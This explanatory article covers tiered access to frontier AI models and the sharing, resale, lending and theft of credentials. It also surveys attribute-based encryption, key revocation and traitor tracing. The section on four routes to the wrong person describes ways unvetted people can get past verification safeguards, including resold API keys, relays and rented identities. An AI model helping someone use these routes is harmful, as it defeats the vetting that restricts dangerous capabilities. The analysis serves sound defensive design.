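# Tiered access to frontier AI models and the resale of credentials

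## How a credential comes to stand for a person

Under tiered access, an AI provider gives some users capabilities that it withholds from others, based on facts it has verified about each user. Security engineers call these facts attributes, and they may include a user's profession, employer or country. By late 2026, two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran such tiers for cybersecurity work, and OpenAI offered another to life scientists in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

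The provider checks a person or an organisation, but from then on its servers deal with a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of who is asking. Passwords, login sessions and physical security keys are all credentials. Programs commonly use an API key, a secret string sent with each request so that the provider knows which account to serve and bill. People can share, sell or lose credentials, or use them on someone else's behalf.

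### One model, several limits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. Providers usually keep the model's files on computers they control, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and gave a rationale for it. A developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy of its files. Once the files are released, the developer cannot take them back or stop the first recipients from passing them on. Withholding part of the model does not help much either. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its outputs were often offensive. Users could get no text from it as released, but those who found substitute code online could use it fully.

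Hosting a model gives the developer finer control. It can make users log in, monitor what they ask, cap the number of requests, withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, and offer different tiers to different kinds of user. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Like a keycard, an API key works for whoever holds it, and because it is a short piece of information, it is as easy to pass on as any file. The provider can still cancel the key and record the requests made with it, which it could not do if it had released the model.

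One reason to vary the limits by user is that the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or an intruder who wants to attack it. A provider that judges the request alone must either risk helping the intruder or refuse the programmer. Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) stated that risk depends on the user and the evidence about that user, as well as on the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described the change as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defence, argues that a blanket refusal can leave defenders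 worse off, because attackers may obtain similar capabilities from openly released models or by stealing advanced ones.

A provider can build a tier by relaxing the safeguards around a model or by training a more permissive version. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI has used both methods. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of how often its models would carry out advanced requests such as bypassing a login system. The general model completed 1.5 percent of them, and 2.0 percent when the outer safeguards were removed for approved users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and reserved for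 a higher tier, completed 95.0 percent, and a stranger who obtains a credential for that tier can use it.

The customer checks come from banking, where laws against money laundering and terrorist financing require institutions to establish who their customers are ("know your customer"). Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed extending these checks to companies that rent out computing power for AI.

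### Verifying, authenticating, authorising

Three steps lie between a person and an answer from a restricted model.

The provider first verifies a person's or organisation's attributes, usually when they apply. Individuals in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme go through government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An organisation may have to show its legal status and security practices. The provider records the result and may renew the check at intervals, but it does not repeat it for every request.

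Authentication happens when a request arrives or a user logs in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the standard account in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Special Publication 800-162; Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), which defines authentication as verifying that the requester has the right to use the identifier presented. For an API key, the server confirms that the key is valid and finds the account it belongs to, without anyone checking a passport again.

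Authorisation is the decision to permit or deny what the requester wants to do. *Asymmetry by Design* uses "authorization" differently, to mean the vetting of applicants, and places it before authentication. NIST's usage is more helpful here because it separates the check on the person from the decision on the request. The two may happen months apart, and in the meantime the provider knows only what it recorded about the person.

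### Attribute-based access control

The same NIST guide defines attribute-based access control, the method that best describes a tiered system. A server decides each request by applying a policy to recorded attributes, each of which has a name and a value, as in "employer = approved". The definition has five elements. The subject is the user or program that makes the request. The object is the protected resource, in this case a model or one of its restricted capabilities. The operation is what the subject wants to do with the object, such as running a prompt. Environment conditions are circumstances that belong to neither the subject nor the object, such as the time, the user's location or the current threat level. The policy is the rule that determines, from the values of all these, whether to allow the request.

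Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with Nancy Smith, a nurse practitioner in a hospital's cardiology department. One hospital rule lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view heart patients' records, so it covers Smith without naming her. If she moves to another department, an administrator changes one value in her record and her access ends. If the department hires ten more nurse practitioners, nobody has to change the rule. Older methods need more upkeep. An access control list names every permitted person, and a file's owner has to remember to remove those who leave. A role-based system handles groups well, but it needs a new role for each unusual combination of conditions.

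The method appeals to an AI company with thousands of applicants because the company can write a policy for "verified defenders" before it knows who they are. But the method assumes that "subjects are bound to trusted identities or identity providers", as Hu and colleagues state on the first page of their introduction. Their guide reasonably leaves the means of authentication to other standards. In a hospital, people as well as software support the assumption, because Smith's colleagues know her face and would notice a stranger at her terminal. A company that serves remote customers has far less evidence of who is behind a request, and often a program sends the request with no person present.

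To deal with doubtful attributes, the guide proposes giving each attribute a confidence score based on the authority that issued it and how recently anyone checked it. The score measures how likely Smith is to be a nurse, not whether Smith is the one asking. Cryptographers have tried to build the attributes into the key itself, so that a server doesn't have to decide who gets access. This is called attribute-based encryption, but the key still works for whoever holds it.

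### Alice and the stranger

Suppose a provider opens its most capable cybersecurity model only to users who are verified defenders, work for an approved employer, and use a strong login. Alice, a security engineer, sends in her documents, and the provider confirms and records her profession and employer. She registers a physical security key, logs in with it, and creates an API key for a program she has written. The provider records that her account meets its standard for strong login.

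When Alice's program sends a request, the server reads the API key, finds her account and looks up the three values. All are true, so the server permits the request. A stranger then gets a copy of the key and sends the same request.

| Condition in the policy | Value when Alice sends the request | Value when the stranger sends it | True of the stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified defender | true | true | no |
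| Approved employer | true | true | no |
| Strong login | true | true | no |
| Decision | permit | permit | |

A server that accepts Alice's credential from a stranger is applying its policy correctly. It bases its decision on the attributes on file for the credential's account, the object, the operation and the environment conditions. If these are the same, the decision is the same, whoever sent the request. A stricter policy does not change this as long as the provider looks up every new condition through the account. The policy could require ten years' experience and a security clearance, and the stranger would still pass the check if Alice's account listed both.

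Real systems work much like the example. On the help page for its cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak, OpenAI explains that when a customer signs in to its coding tool with an API key, access depends on the approved project the key belongs to.

The provider can break the equality by making the policy depend on something that isn't copied along with the key. If it had required someone to touch Alice's physical security key for each session, a copied API key would not have been enough. It can also use the environment conditions. For one of its restricted models, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has organisations register the network addresses they will send requests from, so *e* would differ for a stranger elsewhere. These measures narrow the set of people who could be making the request, but the provider is still inferring a person from evidence about a device or a place.

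Hu and colleagues warn that a system that decides access by attributes alone can lose accountability, and that operators need to link each request to a particular user. But if a stranger is using Alice's credential, a provider that follows this advice will log all of the stranger's requests under Alice's name.

### Four routes to the wrong person

Alice may give a colleague a copy of her key because his own application is taking weeks, or she may sell it to a stranger. Both are key sharing, and she is complicit in both because she knows that someone without the attributes will use the key. The two may deserve different penalties, but the server treats the resulting requests the same way.

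In lending use, Alice keeps the key and sends requests for other people. She might type in a friend's question. On a larger scale, she might run a relay, a service that forwards its customers' requests to a model through accounts that are not in the customers' names. A verified user who does this knowingly is complicit. (A relay can also run on accounts that its operator stole or opened under false names, and then any complicity depends on how the operator got them.) In lending use, all three steps work as designed: the provider verified Alice, the key is hers, and she sends the request.

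It is also the hardest route to define, because security firms routinely do something similar for their customers. The rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* distinguish the two by who operates the model. With separate approval, a firm's staff may use the model on a customer's systems and hand over finished work, such as a report or repaired code, but the customer may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

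A thief can take Alice's key without her cooperation, for instance from a compromised computer, and she may not know until the bill arrives. Even if she was careless, she wants the key cancelled as much as the provider does, and she will put up with some inconvenience to protect the next one. Ordinary account security relies on this common interest. A user who sells a key has the opposite interest and will help the buyer get in.

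When an identity is false or rented, the problem starts earlier, at verification. An applicant may invent a person or use someone else's documents. The person on file then either does not exist or does not know about the account, so no verified user is complicit. Alternatively, a real person may pass the check and rent out the account, and that person is complicit from the start. Banks have long faced the corporate version of this problem. Egan and Heim describe how shell companies hid illicit activity from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which responded with a rule requiring companies to report the people who control them.

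A related AI case became public in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which cites The New York Times, Anthropic cut off several users who had hidden their location and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not know whether they meant to develop a pathogen. The article does not show that they posed as other people, but a provider may also rely on location and purpose when it decides whom to serve.

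OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for the programme, describes identification and use-case checks as a way to reduce misuse in combination with other safeguards, not to prevent all of it. How much these checks can achieve depends heavily on whether the account holder is complicit. A device that protects an account holder from thieves may do little to stop her from lending her access. Tracing a misused key could lead to a seller who has a name, an employer and something to lose, but it could also lead to the victim of a theft or to a person who never existed. Tracing also happens only after the unauthorised user has received the model's answers.

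Any provider that reserves dangerous capabilities for verified people has to determine whether it can prevent them from passing their access to others. If it cannot, it has to decide whether it is enough to trace the access afterwards to the person who passed it on.

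## Theory: what attribute-based encryption promises

Cryptographers have worked on attribute-based encryption for about twenty years. A sender encrypts a message under a policy, and anyone may store or copy the encrypted message. A key decrypts it only if the attributes built into the key satisfy the policy. AI companies do not run their tiers this way. But cryptographers had to define exactly which kinds of cheating their schemes prevent, and the definition does not cover a qualified user who gives away her own working key.

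### From iris scans to policies

Identity-based encryption lets a sender encrypt a message to a name or an email address without first looking up the recipient's public key. In *Fuzzy Identity-Based Encryption* (2005), Sahai and Waters set out to use a biometric, such as an iris scan, as the identity. Two scans of the same eye differ slightly, so they treated an identity as a set of features and let a key decrypt a message if the key's set and the message's set had at least *d* features in common.

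The features could also describe a person's job. In the paper's example, the head of a computer science department encrypts a document for everyone with the attributes "hiring-committee", "faculty" and "systems". The head needs no list of names and can store the document on an untrusted server, because the server doesn't control who can read it.

A policy that only counts shared attributes is crude. *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* (Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters, 2007) describes a scheme of four algorithms that lets the sender write the policy as a formula and attach it to the encrypted message, or ciphertext. The formula can use AND, OR and conditions such as "two of these three".

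| Algorithm | Who runs it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | the authority that issues keys | a security parameter, which sets the size of the numbers | public parameters for everyone, and a master key that the authority keeps secret |
| KeyGen | the authority | the master key and a user's set of attributes | a private key for that set |
| Encrypt | any sender | the public parameters, a message and a policy | a ciphertext, which includes the policy |
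| Decrypt | whoever holds a private key | the public parameters, the ciphertext and the private key | the message, if the key's attributes satisfy the policy |

The authority has to check a person's attributes before it runs KeyGen. After that, the scheme can't check who is using the key, because none of the inputs to Decrypt describes the person running it.

Bethencourt and colleagues also released software, which they illustrated with two new employees, Sara and Kevin. In their example, system administrators can open a security report if they joined before 2000 or belong to the security team. Business staff can open it if they meet two of three conditions: being at executive level five or above, belonging to the audit group, or belonging to the strategy team. Kevin's key opens the report because he is on the business staff at level seven and belongs to the strategy team. Sara is a system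 administrator, but her key fails because she has just joined and isn't on the security team. If Kevin sent her his key file, she could use it to open the report.

*Attribute-Based Encryption for Fine-Grained Access Control of Encrypted Data* (Goyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2006) had already presented the reverse arrangement, called the key-policy form. The sender labels the message with attributes, and the user's key contains the policy. The authority that issues the keys therefore largely determines who can read what, whereas in the ciphertext-policy form the sender does.

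### Why two partial keys do not add up

Lewko and Waters, in *Decentralizing Attribute-Based Encryption* (2011), give the example of a university administrator who encrypts a junior colleague's performance review. The policy admits anyone in the dean's office and anyone who satisfies "Computer Science AND Tenured". One user holds the attributes "Tenured" and "Chemistry", and another holds "Computer Science". Together they have both required attributes, but neither is a tenured computer scientist, so the review should stay closed to them.

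Cryptographers call this property collusion resistance. Bethencourt and colleagues define it to mean that users who combine their keys can open a message only if at least one of them could have opened it alone. They consider it essential, and refuse to count an earlier system as attribute-based encryption because it lacked the property.

Sahai and Waters considered and rejected an obvious design, in which the authority issues a separate key for each attribute, because users could combine their keys. The chemist would contribute his "Tenured" key, the other user would contribute the "Computer Science" key, and together they could read the review. Sahai and Waters needed the parts of a key to work together only if they came from the same user, so they used secret sharing, a way of splitting a number into pieces.

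With two required attributes, the method uses straight lines. Suppose the secret number is 5. For each user, the authority draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 5. It assigns "Tenured" to position 1 and "Computer Science" to position 2 on the horizontal axis, and gives each user the height of their line at the position of each attribute they hold. A tenured computer scientist whose line is 5 + 3x receives the heights 8 and 11. Two points determine a line, so she can trace hers back to the vertical axis and find 5.

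The chemist's line is 5 + 2x, which gives him a height of 7 at "Tenured" (x = 1). The other user's line is 5 + 7x, which gives a height of 19 at "Computer Science" (x = 2). If they pool these two points, the line through them crosses the vertical axis at −5 instead of 5.

The chemist has a second point on his own line, for "Chemistry", and with plain numbers he could use it to find the secret. The real scheme prevents this by hiding the heights in exponents, where users can compute with them but cannot feasibly read them. It relies on a function called a pairing, which multiplies exponents, so e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). The sender chooses a fresh random number s and multiplies the message by a mask, e(g, g)^(sy), where y is the secret that all the lines share. For each required attribute i, the sender adds a piece g^(s·t_i), where t_i is specific to that attribute. The user's key contains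 a matching piece g^(q(i)/t_i), where q(i) is the height of the user's line at i. When the user pairs the two pieces, t_i cancels and e(g, g)^(s·q(i)) remains. Two such values from one line are enough to compute e(g, g)^(s·q(0)), which is the mask because q(0) = y, and the user divides it out. The sender added no piece for "Chemistry", so the chemist has nothing to pair with his second point.

In the ciphertext-policy form, the sender puts the shares into the ciphertext, so the authority has to separate users by instead choosing a random number for each one and mixing it into every part of that user's key. Decryption leaves the mask hidden behind a factor that depends on this number, and only key parts that contain the same number can remove that factor.

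Lewko and Waters extended the idea to attributes from several authorities. A medical organisation might certify that someone is a doctor, and a clinical trial's administrators might certify that the same person is a researcher on it. An AI provider that relies on an employer for one fact and a licensing body for another would be in a similar position. Neither authority makes the whole key, so each computes its part from the user's identifier, and parts made for different identifiers can't be combined. However, a stranger who obtains all of one user's parts has a complete key.

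### A complete key in other hands

Suppose the tenured computer scientist gives the chemist a copy of her key. The points he gets from it all lie on one line, so he can read the review. Collusion resistance does not apply, because she could already open the review alone.

The formal definition of security excludes this case by design. Cryptographers state the definition as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger runs Setup and publishes the public parameters. The attacker may request private keys for as many sets of attributes as it likes, then submits two messages of equal length and a policy that none of those keys satisfies. The challenger picks one of the messages at random and encrypts it under that policy. The attacker may request more keys that don't satisfy the policy, then guesses which message was encrypted. Bethencourt and colleagues call a scheme secure if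 no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly with a probability more than negligibly above one half.

The rule against qualifying keys is unavoidable, because an attacker with such a key would decrypt the message and win every time, and every scheme would fail. A scheme must also be correct, which means that a qualifying key opens the message no matter who holds it. The scheme is therefore working as designed when the chemist decrypts the message with the borrowed key.

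Le, Le and Trinh (2025) explain in *Several Attacks on Attribute-Based Encryption Schemes* that the standard model covers users who pool insufficient attributes, but rests on the assumption that legitimate users leak nothing. They see the threat of being traced as the main deterrent to leaks by insiders.

The designers considered sharing mostly as something users would legitimately want to do. Goyal and colleagues describe someone who wants to show another party a small part of an encrypted log of internet traffic. With ordinary encryption, the owner must either decrypt the entries for the other party, which is lending use, or give up the private key and with it the whole log, which is key sharing. The paper presents both as unattractive chores that better encryption would make unnecessary. The key-policy and ciphertext-policy schemes both let a user derive a more limited key from her own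 and pass it on without going back to the authority. That might be convenient in an office, but if a provider vets each user of a dangerous capability, the scheme itself would let those users admit people nobody had vetted.

### Cao and Liu's objection

In *Remarks on the Cryptographic Primitive of Attribute-based Encryption*, Cao and Liu (2014) argue that key sharing defeats the purpose of attribute-based encryption. They start from ordinary encryption, in which a sender writes to one person, Bob, who can forward the message to his partner Cindy or give her his key. Nobody counts this as a flaw, because the sender was not trying to exclude Bob's partners. But a sender who encrypts under a policy wants to keep out everyone who doesn't qualify, including the friends of those who do.

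Cao and Liu's first premise is that such a message has many intended recipients. Each bears only part of the duty to keep it secret, and is more likely to pass it on than a sole recipient would be. The second is that an authority makes the keys, which are reusable. Users cannot sign anything with them, which Cao and Liu think weakens the legal tie between a key and its holder. The third is that each member of the system will be shut out of some future messages, and so has a reason to want a key with other attributes. Members will therefore exchange keys with as many others as they can, and the policy will not truly exclude anyone who can get a suitable key from another member. Security then "depends on the will of users rather than some intractable assumptions", and Cao and Liu conclude that the method is impractical.

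In their university example, a tenured chemist may well be a close friend of a tenured computer scientist, and if the two exchange keys, each can read everything the other can. Lewko and Waters had in mind two colluders who were both unqualified to read a given file, but here one of the friends is qualified.

Cao and Liu are right that a policy cannot keep out a person who holds a qualified user's key, and that mathematics alone will not change this. But the security definition does not guarantee protection against such a person. Cao and Liu set out the four algorithms and the correctness requirement but omit the security game, which explicitly forbids the attacker to hold a qualifying key. Their criticism is stronger against cryptographers' informal descriptions of their schemes. Lewko and Waters, for instance, write that only users with matching attributes "should be able to decrypt the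 document", which a reader could easily take to rule out the chemist with a borrowed key.

Cao and Liu argue from "users can share" to "impractical", which also requires that users gain by sharing and risk nothing. They give reasons to expect a gain but no evidence of how often people exchange keys. They also leave out the risk that the other party can read everything the key opens for as long as it works, and may pass the key on to others.

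In some settings, key holders gain nothing by sharing their keys. *Portunus* (Ladd, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes how Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic for other firms, uses attribute-based encryption to control which of its data centres can use a customer's encryption keys. The system covers more than 400 data centres and handles millions of requests per second. Cloudflare's own machines hold the attribute-based keys and have no reason to share them, whereas a human user could profit from selling a key. The example therefore refutes the general claim that attribute-based encryption is impractical, but it does not help a provider whose customers might sell their keys.

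The premise that sharing carries no risk was closer to the truth when Cao and Liu wrote. Li, Ren and Kim (2009) had pointed out in *A2BE* that, in every scheme they knew of, a user's key contained only attributes that others might share and nothing specific to that user. *Blackbox Traceable CP-ABE* (Liu, Cao and Wong, 2012; a different Liu and Cao) describes a hypothetical decryption device for sale on eBay. If several users had the attributes it needed, not even the authority could tell whose key was inside. The same three researchers wrote in *Traceable CP-ABE* (2015) that a malicious user might leak access for money because there was little risk of getting caught.

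But the lack of risk came from how cryptographers had designed the keys, and some had begun to change the design years earlier. *Attribute-Based Encryption with Key Cloning Protection* (Hinek, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) proposed a scheme in which a user who passes on a key also gives away personal information. Li and colleagues put user-specific information into the key, and Liu and colleagues built a variant that traces a device to at least one of the keys used to make it. Cao and Liu, who write that cryptographers had neglected the relationships between recipients for a decade, cite none of this work.

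Cao and Liu do point to a remedy. In some older systems for encrypting broadcasts, a key works only once, and in another the operator updates the keys whenever it adds or removes a device. They call these systems immune to key sharing, but that overstates the protection, since a user can still give away a key that works once. The recipient then has to come back for the next message, though, and the user has to agree to share again each time.

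### Keys that work offline and models that do not

Before attribute-based encryption, the usual way to enforce a policy was to keep the data on a trusted server that checked each user before releasing a record. Bethencourt and colleagues wanted to avoid this because anyone who breaks into the server gets the data, and the danger grows as operators store copies in more places. Goyal and colleagues add that an employee with access to the server could steal the data and sell it. A hosted AI model also relies on a trusted server and carries the same risks. The provider has to protect the model's files from intruders and its own staff, and the policy on customers' accounts doesn't protect them from either.

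A decryption key, like an API key, works for whoever holds it. If a provider replaced its API keys with attribute-based ones, Alice, the security engineer in the earlier example, could share hers just as easily. The provider would also gain little from collusion resistance, because its server already achieves this more simply by checking the policy against one account at a time. Two customers who each meet half of the conditions therefore cannot combine their accounts to meet them all.

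Attribute-based encryption differs from a hosted model once a key has changed hands. Anyone with a ciphertext and a working key can decrypt it offline on a private computer. The authority does not learn of the decryption and cannot refuse it.

Revocation is difficult for the same reason. As Bethencourt and colleagues explain, the sender encrypts without looking up the recipients, and so cannot check whether the authority has revoked one of them. The usual remedy is to put a date in the attribute, as in "Computer Science: Oct 17, 2006", but users then have to keep returning for new keys. Bethencourt and colleagues improved on this with a single key that has an expiry date and opens any message dated up to then. If its owner shares the key, it works on new messages until the expiry date and on older ones indefinitely.

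Later researchers have only partly solved the problem of revoking keys. The crudest method, according to *Anonymous Authentication using Attribute-based Encryption* (2025), is to rebuild the entire scheme and issue new keys to everyone. A newer approach is to publish a list of revoked keys and have the remaining users update theirs, but this protects only messages encrypted after the revocation. For older messages, Sahai, Seyalioglu and Waters asked in *Dynamic Credentials and Ciphertext Delegation for Attribute-Based Encryption* (2012) how a storage server that knows no secret keys could alter the ciphertexts it holds so that revoked users can no longer open them. The server cannot alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. *PIRATTE* (2012) makes revocation immediate by adding a proxy, an intermediary server, but this gives up some of the independence from servers that made attribute-based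 encryption attractive.

A hosted model has no equivalent of the downloaded copy, as long as the files stay with the provider. Each new answer requires a new request, which the provider can refuse. Cancelling Alice's key stops the stranger's next request, and no other customer needs a new key. Cloudflare avoided a central online check because, as Ladd and colleagues explain, the round trip adds delay and makes the system less tolerant of failures. A hosted model has both drawbacks anyway, since the provider's own machines have to compute every answer.

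Revoking the key does not take back answers that the stranger has already received, which are like the message that Bob forwarded to Cindy. If the stranger needed only one answer, revoking the key achieves nothing. The provider also has to suspect misuse before it revokes the key, and the stranger's requests arrive under Alice's name.

An AI provider can trace a leaked key more easily than the authority in an ordinary attribute-based scheme can. Each API key belongs to one account, and the provider can look up whose it is. A leaked attribute-based key shows only which attributes it contains, and hundreds of users may share them.

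## Theory: finding out whose key was leaked

A pay television company sends the same encrypted signal to every home, and each subscriber's decoder contains a key that unlocks it. If all the keys are identical, a pirate who copies one can build and sell decoders, and the company cannot tell which subscriber supplied the key. In *Tracing Traitors*, Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994) proposed schemes that give each subscriber a different key, so the company can examine a pirate decoder and identify a subscriber whose key went into it. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing. Chor and colleagues intended it for restricted-access databases as well as broadcasts, and a hosted AI model is more like a database.

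### A different key for every subscriber

In the simplest scheme, each subscriber has an independent key. The company encrypts each block of a programme once, under a short random key, and then encrypts that key separately for every subscriber. The extra traffic grows in proportion to the number of subscribers, as Pinkas notes in the encyclopedia entry *Tracing traitors*. With a million subscribers, the company would have to broadcast a million extra encryptions with every block.

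Chor and colleagues reduced the number of encryptions by building each subscriber's key out of smaller keys that many subscribers share. Suppose the company wants to catch traitors when as many as two combine their keys. It draws up a table of 80 rows and 8 columns and puts an independent small key in each of the 640 cells. Each subscriber gets one small key from every row, chosen at random. To send a block, the company splits the random key into 80 pieces, all of which a decoder needs, and encrypts each piece separately under each of the eight small keys in its row. Every subscriber can then open one copy of each piece, and the company performs 640 encryptions instead of a million.

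A pirate decoder also needs a small key from every row. If two traitors built it, one of them contributed at least 40 of its 80 keys. An innocent subscriber would match about 10 of those keys by chance. The tracer accuses the subscriber with the most matches. The probability that any of the million innocent subscribers matches 40 or more is below one in a hundred million.

The limit of two traitors is this scheme's collusion bound, usually written k. Raising k sharply increases the number of encryptions the company has to broadcast, which is 2k⁴ log N for N subscribers. A bound of ten would require about 400,000, and a bound of thirteen more than the million that the simplest scheme needs. Chor and colleagues also gave more efficient schemes. The later journal version, *Tracing traitors* (2000), improves efficiency further by tracing only decoders that succeed more often than a chosen rate,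 since few people would buy one that unlocks a small fraction of the programmes.

### Opening the decoder or testing it from outside

To count matching keys, the tracer has to read the keys inside the decoder. This is white-box tracing. *Privacy-Preserving Traceable Functional Encryption for Inner Product* (Qiu and Han, 2024) defines it as tracing that starts from a well-formed secret key. In practice, a decoder may be hard to take apart. In black-box tracing, the tracer sends the unopened decoder specially prepared encrypted messages and records which ones it decrypts.

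Either kind of tracing can fail to name anyone, or it can falsely accuse a user whose key was not in the decoder. The usual guarantee is that the procedure names at least one contributor and no innocent users. The guarantee cannot extend to every contributor, because one of them may have handed over a key that the decoder never uses.

A scheme with a collusion bound gives this guarantee only if the number of traitors stays within the bound. A fully collusion-resistant scheme gives it however many users combine their keys, which matters to a company that cannot predict how many customers will sell theirs.

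### Removing one reader at a time

*Fully Collusion Resistant Traitor Tracing with Short Ciphertexts and Private Keys* (Boneh, Sahai and Waters, 2006) describes what became the standard black-box procedure. The tracer shuts out the users one by one until the decoder stops working.

The tracer numbers the users from 1 to N and prepares test messages of N + 1 kinds, numbered from 0 to N. Only users i + 1 to N can read test message i. Everyone can read message 0, which looks exactly like an ordinary broadcast, and nobody can read message N. The tracer sends the decoder many messages of each kind with random contents. The success rate p_i is the fraction of messages of kind i that it decrypts correctly. With four users, the results might look like this:

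| Test message | Users who can read it | Success rate | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.9 | |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | nobody | 0 | 0.1 |

The only difference between messages 2 and 3 is that user 3 can read message 2 but not message 3. The decoder's success rate falls from 0.9 on message 2 to 0.1 on message 3, so the decoder must contain user 3's key.

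A useful decoder's success rate always drops noticeably at some step. It starts at p_0 and ends near 0, because no combination of keys opens message N. The N drops therefore add up to about p_0, and at least one of them must be at least as large as their average, about p_0/N. In the example, that average is 0.9/4, or 0.225.

If user i is innocent, the decoder lacks user i's key, and its success rate changes only negligibly between test messages i − 1 and i. These messages differ only in whether user i can read them, and the scheme has to ensure that nobody can tell them apart without user i's key. Boneh and colleagues call this property index hiding.

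Because the tracer estimates the rates from a sample, Boneh and colleagues set a lower threshold for an accusation, p_0/(4N), which is about 0.056 here. The last drop in the table, from 0.1 to 0, also exceeds this threshold, so the procedure identifies user 4 as well as user 3. This is correct because only user 4's key opens message 3, and the decoder opened a tenth of those messages. With a security parameter of 128, a common setting, their formula requires about 6,300 trials of each kind of message in this example.

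Cryptographers had built on this argument for about twelve years when Goyal, Koppula and Waters (2019) showed in *Collusion Resistant Traitor Tracing from Learning with Errors* that it had a gap. The 2006 definition of index hiding considers an attacker who sees a single test message, but a tracer sends thousands. They constructed an artificial scheme that satisfies all the 2006 definitions even though each test message carries an extra bit computed from its number. One such bit reveals nothing, but over many messages a decoder's success rate can vary with the bit instead of with the keys inside the decoder, and the procedure then accuses someone whose key was never in it. They closed the gap with a stronger definition, in which the attacker may also request one test message. They think the 2006 scheme probably satisfies this definition, but did not prove it.

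The flaw affected the protection of innocent users, which a company would rely on before cancelling a customer's account or going to court. It did not affect the part of the argument that guarantees a drop.

### The price in message length

Most of the research since 1994 has gone into making the messages shorter. Encrypting separately for each user makes index hiding easy to achieve, but the message then has N parts, one for each user. To make test message i, the tracer replaces the first i parts with encrypted zeros, and only user i can detect the change in part i.

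Boneh and colleagues reduced this to about the square root of N. They place the users in a square grid, which for a million users has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and give the message one part for each row and one for each column. Each user combines the part for her row with the part for her column, so about 2,000 parts serve everyone. Because users share parts, the tracer can't spoil one user's part without affecting others.

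The scheme avoids this problem by giving each part two independent components. Suppose the tracer wants to shut out everyone before the fifth user in row 3. The tracer fills the parts for rows 1 and 2 with random values, which excludes all the users there. In columns 1 to 4, the tracer randomises only one component, and constructs the parts for rows 4 to 1,000 so that this component has no effect in those rows. The first four users in row 3 can no longer read the message, but the users below them in the same columns still can.

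In the scheme Goyal, Koppula and Waters first presented in 2018, message length grows polynomially in the logarithm of the number of users. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and doubling the number of users adds only one to it. The scheme's security depends on "learning with errors" (LWE), the assumption that it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations when each contains a small random error. An earlier scheme had messages of similar length but relied on program obfuscation, and cryptographers had already attacked several of the proposed foundations for that. *Traitor-Tracing from LWE Made Simple and Attribute-Based* (Chen, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, 2018) soon simplified the Goyal, Koppula and Waters construction.

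*Optimal Traitor Tracing from Pairings* (Zhandry, 2024) presents a scheme whose keys and messages stay the same size however many users there are. It uses pairings, the multiplying functions found in much attribute-based encryption. The best earlier schemes based on pairings grew in size at least as fast as the cube root of N, the number of users.

Growth rates don't show how fast a scheme runs. *Traitor Tracing Without Trusted Authority from Registered Functional Encryption* (Branco, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports times of about 50 milliseconds to encrypt and 4 to decrypt in a trial implementation for 1,024 users. Message length is no longer a serious obstacle to tracing, at least for groups of that size.

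### Tracing keys that contain attributes

An authority can make attribute-based keys traceable by building a number unique to the user into each key, alongside the attributes that many users share. A key can then decrypt a test message only if its attributes satisfy the policy and its user's number is above i. The tracer chooses a policy that the pirate device satisfies and raises i as before.

The traceable scheme that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2012 is fully collusion-resistant, and its overhead grows more slowly than the number of users. They designed it for a device whose seller advertises the attributes it contains, but they also considered a device that someone finds on a black market and hands to the police. In that case the authority knows only that the device opens messages under a certain policy. The scheme can still trace the device, but the proof covers only attackers who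 commit in advance to the policy they will target. An investigator who finds a resold AI account may be in a similar position, knowing what the account can do but not what its holder had to prove to get it.

Qiu and Han consider the early black-box schemes of this kind impractical because of the mathematical groups they need. Their scheme is white-box and works for a related form of encryption. To protect users' privacy, the authority issues a key without learning who the user is, and only a designated tracer can recover the identity from a leaked key.

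Many tracing schemes, including that of Boneh and colleagues, give one trusted party a secret tracing key. Datta, Schädlich and Tairi (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Authority (Attribute-Based) Traitor Tracing*, instead divide the power to accuse among several authorities. Each message carries one policy on who may read it and another on which authorities must act together to name a traitor. Datta and colleagues also prove that the scheme is secure if some of the authorities are corrupt from the start. Its single-authority version is the first ciphertext-policy scheme of its kind to achieve what cryptographers regard as the best possible growth in sizes.

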